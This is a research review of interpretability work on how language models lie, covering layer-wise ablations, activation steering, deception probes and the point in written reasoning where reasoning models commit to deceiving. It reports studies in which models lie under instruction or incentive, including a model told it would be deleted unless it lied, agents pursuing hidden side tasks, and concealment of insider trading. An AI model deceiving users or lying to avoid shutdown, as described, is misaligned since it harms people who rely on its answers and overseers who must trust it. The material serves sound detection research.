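The biggest gain comes from the 11th to 15th positions from the end. The scripted opening is about a dozen tokens long, so these positions probably include its first words and the markers that end the user's turn. The model seems to form part of the lie there, before it reaches the position where it must answer.

Huan and colleagues studied the tokens that the fixed chat template places between the user's question and the model's reply in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. These tokens are a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", and a marker that closes the header. Huan and colleagues call them dummy tokens because they are the same in every conversation and add nothing to the question. But the model runs all its layers at each of them, so it can do more computation before it starts its reply.

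In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the lens favoured Canberra at the question mark, even though the instruction to lie came before the question. At the marker that opens the header, it showed three false cities. The final layer switched to the next token of the template at these positions, so none of the cities was output there. At the last position, the model answered Melbourne.

In this example, falsehood replaces truth from one token position to the next, so a study that examines only the last position would miss the override. The example also suggests that the model shifted to false cities before it selected a particular one, since Melbourne wasn't among the three earlier candidates. However, this is one example, and Huan and colleagues saw similar early guesses at these positions when the model told the truth, so the lens readings alone don't show that the template tokens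 do anything specific to lying.

### The order of events in a smaller model

Huan and colleagues switched off parts of the model at these positions on 200 prompts. Another language model then scored how convincing each answer was as a lie.

| What they switched off | Where lying suffered most | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks at the template tokens | Layers 1 to 15 | 3% to 47% |
| Attention from the template tokens to the subject, such as "Australia" | Around layer 10 | 31% |
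| Attention from the template tokens to words such as "lie" | Around layers 11 to 12 | 34% to 38% |
| Attention output at the last token | Around layer 13 | 41% |

Huan and colleagues interpret this as a sequence in which the template tokens receive information about the subject of the question and then about the instruction to lie, the MLP blocks combine the two, and the result reaches the last token around layer 13.

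The order of the first two steps is uncertain. In those tests, the researchers blocked attention in five layers at a time and reported each result under the middle layer. A window centred on layer 10 covers layers 8 to 12, and one centred on layer 12 covers layers 10 to 14, so the two overlap. The instruction also came before the question, so the question's tokens could already contain information from it. Later tokens could then get that information from the question even when their attention to the word "lie" was blocked.

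The results show why a layer number means little without a token position. The instruction matters at the template tokens around layers 11 to 12, and the last token depends on the result at layer 13. Researchers who probed only the last token might conclude that the whole process started at layer 13.

To test whether the model uses the template tokens in the same way for honest answers, Huan and colleagues switched off the MLP blocks and attention at those tokens when the prompt simply asked the question. This had little effect except for a dip around layer 2, which they attribute to the model phrasing the truth in a way that their scoring didn't recognise. They conclude that the model uses these tokens as a scratchpad only for lying.

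That conclusion goes too far, because the honest prompt contained only a question, while the lying prompt also contained an instruction. The model might use the template tokens for any instruction that changes the usual answer, such as "Answer in Spanish" or "Name the country's second-largest city". Either of these would have made a better comparison, since neither requires the model to lie.

### Removing twelve heads

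Huan and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of heads that the lies depended on. They switched off the head whose removal reduced lying most, kept it off, and repeated the search among the remaining heads. They used questions that the model almost always answered correctly when asked normally and almost always answered falsely when told to lie. Removing 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced the rate of wrong answers under the lying prompt to the hallucination rate, meaning the rate of wrong answers without any instruction to lie.

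Damage to the model is a much less likely explanation here than in the true-or-false experiment. A damaged model can give the right verdict half the time by chance, but it is unlikely to produce "Canberra" that way. The effect also appeared in a longer answer. When asked for an untruthful account of Jeff Bezos, the model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads removed it described the founder of Amazon.

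But the result doesn't distinguish between a model that can no longer lie and one that no longer receives the instruction to lie. If the 12 heads carried that instruction to the place where the answer forms, removing them would make the model answer as if it had been asked an ordinary question. Wrong answers would then fall to the level that Huan and colleagues observed.

They also changed the model's behaviour without removing anything. They calculated the main direction in which activations differed between prompts to lie and prompts to be honest, and added a multiple of it at layers 10 to 15. Under a prompt to lie, this raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, and the opposite change lowered it to zero. In a related test, the activations kept moving toward those of truthful answers after the altered layers, so the later layers seem to have continued the change that began in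 the middle layers.

*Representations in Motion* independently tested the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, using true-or-false statements. It patched each head's average output from lying runs into honest runs, one head at a time. The heads with the largest effects were in layers 13 to 15 (41% to 47% depth), and patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing. Two different tasks and methods therefore point to nearly the same part of the model.

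Other models may not follow this pattern. Huan and colleagues repeated their ablations on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and found a similar structure in later layers. They give the range as layers 13 to 23 (46% to 82% depth) in one place and layers 10 to 20 (36% to 71%) in another. Both ranges extend well into the second half of the model, so "early" describes the two Llama models rather than lying in general.

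### Why restoring the truth doesn't locate the choice

Patching reveals only what differs between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds the components that deal with the person, but not those that recognise that the answer should be a country, because both prompts require a country. Similarly, patching between an honest and a lying prompt about the same statement won't find components that retrieve the truth in the same way under both prompts, but it might find any that pass on the instruction.

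Suppose a head at layer 12 copies the instruction to lie, another at layer 20 combines it with the truth to work out the false answer, and a third at layer 50 promotes that answer. If each head depends on the one before and there is no other route, patching any one of them into its honest state restores the truthful answer. Patching would therefore identify all three, and the head at layer 12 would look as important as the one at layer 20, even though it only copies the instruction.

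The patch may also carry the honest verdict along with a signal to be honest, because Campbell and colleagues took the honest activations from a run on the same statement. Taking the activations from a statement with the opposite truth value could separate the two. Suppose the model is lying about a true statement and the patch comes from an honest run on a false one. The model should switch to "True" if the heads carry a signal to be honest, and keep saying "False" if they carry the verdict.

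*The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deception by reasoning models, includes a similar control. Patching selected heads with honest activations reduced the likelihood of committing to deception by 58% in one model and 53% in another. When the activations were shuffled so that they came from non-matching examples, the reductions were 33% and 34%. Patching random heads gave reductions of 10% and 14%. More than half of the effect seems to come from a general push toward honesty, and the rest depends on the particular example.

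The average outputs in *Representations in Motion* may serve the same purpose. If the averages are taken over equal numbers of true and false statements, they can't contain the verdict on any one statement. They would then carry mainly the instruction, which later layers would have to apply to each statement.

Redundancy creates a further problem, as results from Llama-2-70b show. When Campbell and colleagues told the model to answer "in a deceptive manner", patching honest outputs into the 46 heads raised its accuracy on statements about companies from 2.3% to 97.7%. Patching lying outputs into the same heads during an honest run lowered accuracy only from 98.4% to 95.3%. The heads' honest outputs were enough to make the model answer truthfully, but it could usually do so without them.

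The same asymmetry may grow with model size. Pandey found that the heads shared by sycophancy and fact-checking were both sufficient and necessary for the effect he measured in Mistral-7B, but only sufficient in two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The few heads identified by a patching experiment may therefore be one of several sets that can produce the same behavior. Huan and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, since no other heads made up for the 12 they removed.

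### Lying, or any instruction to reverse an answer

A model that answers "False" to every true statement may be lying, or it may be using "True" and "False" with their meanings swapped. The output is the same in both cases, and the computation might be too. Campbell and colleagues included a prompt that could have helped to tell the two apart. It tells the model to output "True" if the statement is false and "False" if it is true, without mentioning lying.

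The model mostly ignored this instruction. Its accuracy on the science statements stayed between 81% and 91%, depending on the scripted opening, when complete obedience would have brought it close to zero. The patch therefore had hardly any reversal to undo, and the result is almost no evidence about whether the 46 heads handle reversal in general. The prompt used to select those heads doesn't separate deceit from reversal either, because it both calls the model deceitful and tells it to give the opposite of the correct answer.

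Campbell and colleagues also tried prompts that kept the scripted opening but told the model to answer in a "lying", "deceptive" or "inaccurate" manner. The model gave the wrong verdict on more than 90% of the science statements with each prompt. Patching the 46 heads raised accuracy to 88% for "lying" and 89% for "deceptive", but only to 44% for "inaccurate". If the heads performed every reversal, the patch should have worked about equally well for all three. The heads may respond to something about deceit, or only to wording that resembles the prompt Campbell and colleagues used to select them.

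*Representations in Motion* offers evidence for the opposite view. In one task, Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say on which side Bob sees it. The correct answer is the reverse of the answer for Alice, but giving it isn't lying. For both this task and lying, the researchers measured how much the direction between the two possible answers changed through the layers, using the largest drop in cosine similarity from the first half of the layers to the second. A complete reversal from parallel to opposite would score 2. Lying scored 1.45 on average, and taking Bob's perspective scored 1.40.

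The measure isn't very selective, because it picks the largest drop it can find. Sycophancy scored 1.16, which was no higher than expected from shuffled labels. Ordinary errors scored 0.88, which was higher than expected from shuffled labels, even though the researchers had included them as a case without reversal. Still, the similar scores for lying and perspective-taking show that a reversed direction is not specific to deceit. The patching experiment also doesn't prove that the reversal causes the lie. As the researchers patched more heads, the reversal and the change in the answer increased together, which they take as a sign of a common cause.

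The head-patching experiment covered only the lying task, so the two tasks could use different heads to produce similar patterns. Testing the lying heads on the question about Bob would show whether the tasks share them.

A closer comparison would adapt the label-swapping control that Chen and colleagues used for sycophancy. The model would judge the same statements under an ordinary honest prompt, an instruction to lie, and a prompt that openly defines "True" as the code for a false statement. Llama-2-70b did not follow the last prompt reliably, so the test might need a newer model or a few worked examples. Heads that mattered for both the lie and the code might be part of a general reversal mechanism, while heads that mattered only for the lie would more likely be specific to lying, provided they still mattered when the instruction was reworded.

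## Whether strategic deception is decided at a different depth from reflexive falsehood

In the experiments so far, a prompt asked for a false answer, showed a pattern of wrong labels or stated a user's mistaken opinion, and the model rarely had to consider what anyone would come to believe. Jayabahu's secret-bit game included a rival to mislead, but the prompt or the training determined when the model lied. Safety researchers worry more about lies a model tells because someone's false belief would serve a goal. There are reasons to expect a model to decide on such lies in later layers than it does for cued falsehoods, but also reasons to expect it to decide in earlier ones.

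### The case for a later decision

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, describe a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The claim could be a hallucination or sycophancy, or it could serve a goal such as keeping the user engaged. In their taxonomy, the claim is strategic deception only if the model has an objective, represents that misleading the recipient would advance that objective, and selects the false output for that reason. They therefore expect a strategically deceptive model to encode the recipient's beliefs and the value of misleading the recipient, as well as the truth.

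This is a prediction about what the model encodes, and it takes a further argument to reach one about depth. A layer can use only what earlier computation has produced. A cued falsehood needs a trigger and a response associated with it, and a single attention head might connect the two. A strategic lie needs the truth, the goal and the listener's current belief. If $\ell$ is the layer at which each of these becomes available, the choice of answer can't come before the last of them:

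$$\ell_{\text{choice}} \geq \max(\ell_{\text{truth}}, \ell_{\text{goal}}, \ell_{\text{listener}})$$

Suppose the goal is available at layer 8, the listener's belief at layer 12 and the truth at layer 14. Because the model can work on all three in parallel, it can choose its answer at layer 14, no later than if the choice depended on the truth alone. The choice is delayed only if the goal or the listener's belief takes longer to work out than the truth. If inferring that a buyer has read an inspection report but not its last page takes until layer 20, the lie will settle at least six layers later.

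The hypothesis is therefore strongest when lies that need a real inference about the listener are compared with falsehoods that don't depend on the truth. It is weaker when they are compared with instructed lies on true-or-false questions, because the model also has to work out the truth before it can tell those.

### The case for an earlier one

A goal usually appears in the prompt well before the question. Suppose a system prompt describes a salesman on commission and a car with a bad gearbox. While processing those lines, the model might already encode a policy of denying defects. When the buyer asks about the gearbox, the model would only have to retrieve that policy at the answer position. The lie could then be decided at as early a layer as a cued falsehood, and earlier than an instructed lie for which the model needs many layers to work out the true answer. Huan and colleagues similarly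 found that Llama-3.1-8B partly prepares instructed lies at the template tokens before the answer.

The limit on depth still applies when the model prepares the answer at earlier positions. An attention head in layer 20 can copy from an earlier token only what the first 19 layers computed there. If the model needs 25 layers to work out the policy, no later position can use it before layer 26, however long the prompt is. Written reasoning avoids this limit because each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer.

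The early-goal account also makes strategic deception and reflexive falsehood less distinct. A salesman who decided in the morning to deny every defect may answer the afternoon's questions out of habit. His lies still depend on what buyers will believe, since he would drop the policy if every buyer had the inspection report. But that dependence need not appear in the computation that produces each answer.

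### Telling conditioned from tactical deception

Testing either prediction requires examples of strategic deception, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have enough that they can label with confidence. They adapt a scheme from the study of animals:

- Passive deception doesn't depend on circumstances. A stick insect's body looks like a twig whether or not a predator is near.
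- Conditioned deception is a response to a cue. An opossum plays dead when threatened. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.
- Tactical deception happens because of its effect on someone else's mind, as when a poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold.

Reflexive falsehood corresponds to conditioned deception, and strategic deception to tactical deception.

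A single act rarely shows whether deception is conditioned or tactical. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit becomes the better explanation.

The same problem arises with a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded a bias against certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from those countries more critically. It could be planning how to get past the monitor each time, or it could have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues expect that it is a habit, because the training was so narrow, but think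 that only further investigation could settle the question.

Role-play makes the labels even less reliable. MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that the facility was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was likely to write such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher. If the model treats the prompt as fiction, it may not be trying to deceive anyone.

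A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. On the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always got it to state its real identity again. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

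These errors would distort any comparison of depth. If strategic lies settle at 80% of a model's depth and role-played ones at 60%, but three-quarters of the lies that a study labels strategic are role-play, the study's average for strategic lies would be 65%, and most of the difference would disappear. Answers that reflect a changed belief should show no override, because the model has no competing answer to suppress.

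### Whether strategic deception has a layer of its own

Even with correct labels, researchers might not find one characteristic depth. Smith and colleagues point out that a probe can generalise only if a consistent internal mechanism accompanies deception. In the easiest case, a "deception" feature would activate whenever the model deceived someone. But they expect that, by default, conditioned kinds of deception use separate mechanisms for separate cues. Two reflexive falsehoods could then be as far apart in depth as either is from a strategic lie.

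Strategic deception might lack a common mechanism too. Smith and colleagues compare a strategically deceptive model to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to uncover an attack by another. The program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because each one results from a general search for good moves. They don't think language models work exactly this way, but a model that weighed the consequences of each answer could arrive at a lie without any component that represents lying.

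*The Secret Agenda* describes a game of hidden roles based on Secret Hitler. The model plays the secret Fascist leader, starting from a made-up transcript that runs up to the sixth round. The other players then demand to know which side it is on, and an honest answer would probably lose it the game. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only a couple of times and none played more than 30 times.

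When a Gemma 2 model lied, most features that an automatic system had labelled as deception-related stayed inactive, including one for "deception and betrayal". Only a feature labelled as secrecy in interactions activated reliably. The researchers then turned more than a hundred deception-related features up and down in Llama-3.3-70B, but the model kept lying about its role. Using the same method on a banana feature did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

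Unlabeled features did better in a second experiment, where they separated responses that made an illegal insider trade from refusals. But the features that separated them best concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, so they may reflect the topic of the responses. Making an illegal trade is also different from lying about it. Neither experiment shows in which layers a deceptive answer was decided.

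### Probes for goal-driven deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using prompts instructing it to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on scenarios with a motive to deceive, such as concealing insider trading or hiding abilities in a safety evaluation. According to Huan and colleagues' summary, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. The probes used activations from layer 22 of 80 (27.5% of the model's depth), which suggests that instructed and goal-driven deception share some signal by that layer. The results don't show which kind is decided at an earlier layer, because both were measured only at layer 22.

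Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used the same kind of training data to compare all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They took 306 true facts, such as the reclassification of Pluto as a dwarf planet in 2006, and cut the last five words from each. They put a prompt describing either an honest or a deceptive assistant before each fragment, and applied their probes only to the fragment. The AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20 (34% to 63% depth) and exactly 1 at layers 12 and 13.

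This training data contains no lies, because the fragments are identical under both prompts and the text stops before the model could complete one falsely. The probe therefore detects that the prompt has described a deceptive assistant, and deception is "decided" at that point only in the sense that the model has encoded the instruction. The probes also did best on new data that shared this design. The best probe scored 0.992 on a test set where the answers were identical and only the background information made one deceptive. On role-play scenarios where the answers themselves differed, the best score was 0.706, compared with 0.964 for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on the 70-billion-parameter model.

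Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the problem of intent by looking only for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. They assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts and trained probes that combine six layers, evenly spaced from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. In one test, two models with different hidden goals used the same words to deny having a goal that only one of them had. Even without the models' written reasoning, the probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995, which the wording can't explain.

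In a test with software agents that pursued a hidden side task, the best probe scored 0.987, and the best monitor that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977. But the researchers had told the agents to pursue the side task, so the result isn't evidence about goals that a model adopts unprompted.

These probes also can't show at which layer a decision is made. Six layers spread across that range are 12 percentage points of depth apart, or almost ten layers in an 80-layer model, and the strongest probe combines all six into one score. Hollinsworth and colleagues also often add a follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", with the answer already filled in, so the probe reads activations from after the lie. This can help detect lies, but it can't establish when the model chose to lie.

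### Why the best layer for detection is not the layer of decision

A probe's best layer depends on what its labels require it to distinguish. Using the same model and methods, Bajwa and Poesio found that deception was easiest to detect at layer 12 and sycophancy at layer 19 (59% depth). Their deception probe only has to recognise a persona, while their sycophancy probe has to combine what the reply says with whether the user was right, because the data include honest agreement with correct users. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the later layer to this added complexity. The seven-layer gap may therefore not contradict the timing hypothesis, even though sycophancy is the more reflexive behaviour and the hypothesis predicts that it comes earlier.

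Interventions can also work best at different layers from detection. Bajwa and Poesio added each probe direction to the model's activations and measured how the model's judgment of a transcript changed. For sycophancy, the effect was largest at layers 6 to 10, well before the best detection layer. For deception, it was largest at layers 11 to 15, which include the best detection layer. Even there, the intervention mostly changed whether the model judged a transcript to be deceptive. The deceptiveness of the model's own replies changed by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale on the two new test sets.

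A reversed probe can make one depth look better than another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared 20% and 66% depth in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four kinds of lie. The first pair of AUROCs below comes from a linear probe trained on other deception data. The second comes from a probe trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using the model's activations after a question about whether the last response was deceptive.

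| Lie | Other data, 20% | Other data, 66% | Same kind, 20% | Same kind, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a false identity when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, which training made a secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a user with a harmful aim | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

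Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the best depth varies by dataset. For wrong answers to harmful users, the AUROC is 0.64 at the shallower layer and 0.31 at the deeper one. An AUROC of 0.31 means that the probe usually ranked the lies as more honest than the truths. Reversing its output would give 0.69, so the deeper layer separates the two groups slightly better. With probes trained on the right kind of lie, no pair differs by more than 0.07, so there is little sign that the best depth depends on the kind of lie.

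*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that system prompt design explained 70.6% of the differences in performance across 2,000 probes, far more than the choice of layer. So if one study probes instructed lies and another probes lies with a motive, a difference between their best layers could easily come from the prompts.

### Lies with an instruction and lies with an incentive

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) makes the closest direct comparison. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B a fact and a question about it, in prompts that told the model to be honest, told it to deceive, or only described a situation with an incentive to deceive. Another language model judged whether the replies to the incentive prompts were honest. Probes worked best at layer 35 of 80 (44% depth), but Luikham doesn't give separate best layers for instructed and uninstructed deception.

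Instructed and uninstructed deception had a good deal in common. For made-up answers, the directions that separated honest from deceptive replies in the two cases had a cosine similarity of 0.52, while unrelated directions would have about 0.01. A probe trained on uninstructed deception classified instructed replies with 98% accuracy. Training on instructed deception and testing on uninstructed replies gave only 89%, even with the best choice of training position.

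The result most relevant to the early-goal account comes from a probe at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. If the incentive had already settled the answer, the probe should predict whether the model will deceive. For uninstructed deception, it was 53% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. This suggests that the model often hadn't committed to lying by then, or had done so in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Random sampling may also limit the probe's accuracy. If the same prompt can produce either a lie or the truth, depending on which tokens the model samples, no probe of the prompt's activations can predict the outcome perfectly.

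Yet that same position gave the best directions for changing the model's behaviour. Luikham took the average difference in activations between prompts that led to deceptive and honest replies, and subtracted it at layers 19 to 32 (24% to 40% depth). The direction from uninstructed deception made 86% of the made-up answers honest. The direction from instructed deception changed 97%, and random directions changed 35% on average. The 86% and 97% match 25 and 28 cases out of 29, so the two directions may not really differ. Averaging over many prompts can evidently reveal a usable signal that is too weak to classify single cases. He applied the change at every token, including those of the reply, so the result doesn't show that the model makes its choice at the end of the prompt.

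Huan and colleagues also found that instructed and goal-driven lies have something in common. They used a language model as a sales agent in a three-round conversation with a buyer. Steering the model with a direction for lying made the agent more honest but usually reduced its sales. At a given level of honesty, though, the steered agent generally sold more than one that was only prompted to be honest.

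### Hallucinations, lies and trained falsehoods

Huan and colleagues also compared lies with hallucinations, which separates deception from ordinary error. They took Llama-3.1-8B's activations for correct answers, hallucinations (wrong answers to honest prompts) and lies that the prompt requested, and reduced them to two main directions. The three groups were hard to tell apart in the first few layers. Between about layers 4 and 10 (13% to 31% depth), the lies moved away from the other two groups. Correct answers and hallucinations also began to separate in these layers, and separated more clearly in deeper ones, but they generally stayed closer to each other than to the lies.

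As in Dombrowski and Corlouer's study, both the instruction and the answer differed, so the early separation may reflect only how early the model encodes the request to lie. One of the lying prompts also supplied the false claim that Paris is the capital of Germany.

The clearest contrast between trained reflexes and other lies comes from models' ratings of their own answers. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) had models rate each answer from 0 to 1 on belief, which is how likely the answer is to be true, and commitment, which is how firmly the model could defend it. The paper compared instructed deception with deception that arose from conflicting incentives, using a separate model to judge which responses were deceptive.

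When three models were instructed to deceive, average belief was between 0.05 and 0.12. Commitment was between 0.21 and 0.52, and higher still when the prompt demanded maximum certainty. Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash also showed higher commitment than belief when they deceived without being told to give a false answer, but not when they answered honestly. When Asad and colleagues removed the original context and asked again, belief scores were 0.16 to 0.56 for these uninstructed deceptive answers and 0.77 to 0.81 for the honest ones. The wide range for the deceptive answers may mean that some were sincere mistakes.

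Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a female name. These wrong answers are close to pure reflexive falsehoods. With the female-name trigger, a Gemma model and a Qwen model rated their false answers 0.84 and 0.87 for belief, about as high as true ones. Asad and colleagues say that the models behave as though they believe the false answers. If so, a logit lens might show no override.

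The model's report of its belief could also be another triggered falsehood, because the trigger was still in the prompt when the model made it. That would fit Mallen and colleagues' finding that middle-layer probes usually still gave the correct answer in models of this kind. Self-reports also provide no direct evidence about layers. In a separate test on Qwen, Asad and colleagues could detect from the activations that the model recognised deception, but they found no evidence that this recognition was active while the model wrote its answer.

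### The missing comparison

No study appears to compare the settling layers of reflexive and strategic falsehoods on matched answers. Existing studies change the questions, prompts, token positions or wording of the answers along with the kind of lie. Any of these other changes could shift the settling layer by more than the effect the hypothesis predicts.

Matching the questions is especially important because models lie far less often when they aren't instructed to. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9% of low-trust cases when it had only an incentive and in 88% when it had an instruction. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rate rose from 53% to 86%. The few questions on which Gemini lies without an instruction may be unusual, so a fair test would compare those lies with instructed lies on the same questions.

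Some of the materials for comparing the two already exist. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, used 5,497 true-or-false statements on the same six topics as Campbell and colleagues' study of instructed lying. Instead of instructing a reasoning model to lie, they told it that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth and would stay in operation if it lied. They detected the resulting deception from the model's activations with 89% accuracy. But because they told the model that lying was the way to survive, it could treat the threat as an instruction to lie, without considering what the user believes.

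A stronger design would add a listener whose knowledge varies. Suppose a buyer asks a seller model about a defect, and the model answers "yes" or "no". The buyer has seen the inspection report in one version but not in the other. Researchers would count a lie as strategic only if it disappeared when the buyer already knew the truth. They would compare it with a triggered falsehood and an instructed lie that give the same one-word answer to the same question, and with an honest answer to that question.

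The timing hypothesis predicts that the strategic lie will settle later than the triggered one, and later still when the buyer's knowledge is harder to infer. The early-goal account predicts little or no delay if the prompt describes the goal and the buyer before the question, and a longer delay if the description comes after the question. Patching the buyer's knowledge from one version into the other, at each layer and token position, would show where that knowledge stops affecting the answer.

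## When the decision is made in the written reasoning

In most of the experiments so far, the model answered without writing anything first. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, before they answer. Since every token takes its own forward pass, a model can settle on a lie many passes before it gives its answer. Llama-3.1-8B does this on a small scale when it prepares lies at the chat-template tokens, but a chain of thought can also state the decision outright.

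In the study described next, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers, wrote about 630 words on average before answering. Suppose it has just written "So I'll tell the buyer there is no leak" and then answers "No". A logit lens might show "No" settling 80% of the way through the layers, as ordinary tokens often do, but the layers may only be copying a conclusion from the text. In that case, the depth shows only where the copying happens, and the larger question is which sentence in the reasoning decided the answer.

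### Resampling from each sentence

Merrill and Srivastava, in *The Point of No Return*, looked for that sentence in four reasoning models. They built five settings in which deception can pay:

- In Bluff, players put cards face down and claim a rank.
- A maze guide earns more the longer the explorer wanders.
- An investment adviser earns commission on a bad product.
- A used-car seller knows of hidden defects.
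- A job candidate can invent a competing offer.

The rules of each setting determine whether a move counts as deceptive, so nobody has to judge the model's intentions.

To test a sentence, they cut the chain of thought after it, let the model continue from there 50 times, and counted the continuations that ended in a deceptive move. For sentence $k$, this gives a deception rate and a change from the sentence before:

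$$\hat{p}(k) = \frac{\text{deceptive continuations after sentence } k}{50}, \qquad \Delta_k = \hat{p}(k) - \hat{p}(k-1)$$

Merrill and Srivastava count a rise of more than 0.3 in the rate of deceptive continuations from one sentence to the next as a commitment to deception, and a fall of more than 0.3 as a commitment to honesty. For example, if 10 of the 50 continuations after sentence 20 are deceptive and 32 of the 50 after sentence 21 are, the rate rises by 0.44, from 0.20 to 0.64, which counts as a commitment to deception. With 50 samples per sentence, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 0.10, so the threshold is roughly three standard errors.

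Testing every sentence would have taken too much compute, so they searched for the point where the rate first passed one half and then refined the interval with the largest rise, testing 14 or 15 sentences per chain. The table gives the share of chains with a commitment sentence and the average position of the first such sentence, with 50% meaning halfway through the chain.

| Model | Deceptive chains with a commitment | Position | Honest chains with a commitment | Position |
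|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41% | 58% | 34% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58% | 67% | 21% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26% | 66% | 37% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16% | 57% | 71% | 53% |

The models commit fairly late in their written reasoning, whether to deception or to honesty. Llama commits to deception earlier than to honesty, GPT-OSS slightly later, and the two Qwen models at about the same point. These figures therefore don't consistently show that a model takes longer to settle on a lie than on the truth.

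In three of the four models, most deceptive chains have no commitment sentence. The deception rate may have risen gradually or been high from the start. A model that deceives in 80% of its attempts at a prompt can end up deceiving every time without the rate rising by 0.3 at any point.

The choice of prompts also favours late decisions. Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations in which the same model sometimes deceived and sometimes didn't, and took one chain of each kind from each situation. This excludes every situation in which the prompt alone settles the outcome, so the study can't show how common those are.

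Human readers usually recognised the commitment sentences. The majority predicted deception in 26% of cases when the extract stopped just before the commitment sentence, and in 79% when the extract included it. In a second test, readers looked for the sentence where the decision became clear. About a third of the time, they answered that no decision was clear yet, but when the majority picked a sentence, it matched the detected one 97% of the time.

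It is less clear whether these are strategic lies. No prompt included an instruction to deceive, but the maze guide's prompt included one to keep the explorer in the maze longer, and the car seller had to choose between two actions labelled as disclosing and concealing the defect. A misplayed card also counts as deceptive, even if the model chose it by mistake. The settings do not vary what the listener knows.

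### Attention at the commitment sentence

In Bluff, the attention of the commitment sentence's last token shifted toward that sentence and the one just before it, and away from older text. This makes sense if the model is building a plan from what it has just written.

To test whether this holds elsewhere, Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four settings to predict commitment sentences in the fifth. Classifiers that used only the words reached an AUROC of at most 0.54, barely above chance. Those that used attention patterns reached 0.64 to 0.73, and adding activations from the last layer raised this to between 0.70 and 0.76. These scores are above chance but too low to identify individual commitments reliably. Attention patterns predicted commitments to honesty about as well, so the shift seems to accompany settling on a course of action, honest or not. The useful attention features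 came from early, middle and late layers, which doesn't support the idea that commitment has a characteristic depth.

They then used Bluff alone to select attention heads for patching. For each commitment sentence, they sampled an honest continuation of the same text and pasted the heads' outputs from that continuation into the deceptive sentence. They chose the smallest set of heads for which patching at least halved the deceptive sentence's average probability per token, and tested the same heads in the other settings. The table shows the percentage drop in that probability.

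| Model | Heads patched | Bluff | Other settings | Other settings, shuffled | Other settings, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 58 | 53 | 19 | 13 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53 | 48 | 21 | 11 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 46 | 31 | 21 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75 | 77 | 69 | 29 |

The effect carried over almost fully to other settings in three models, and about two-thirds of it carried over in Llama. These results are averages over three of the other settings for Qwen-7B and all four for the rest of the models.

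The shuffled activations came from deceptive sentences in unrelated chains, so any fall they cause must come from disruption rather than a push towards honesty. In the other settings, honest activations did much better than shuffled ones in the two Qwen models. The advantage was only 10 points in Llama and 8 in GPT-OSS, each with a standard error of about 5 points.

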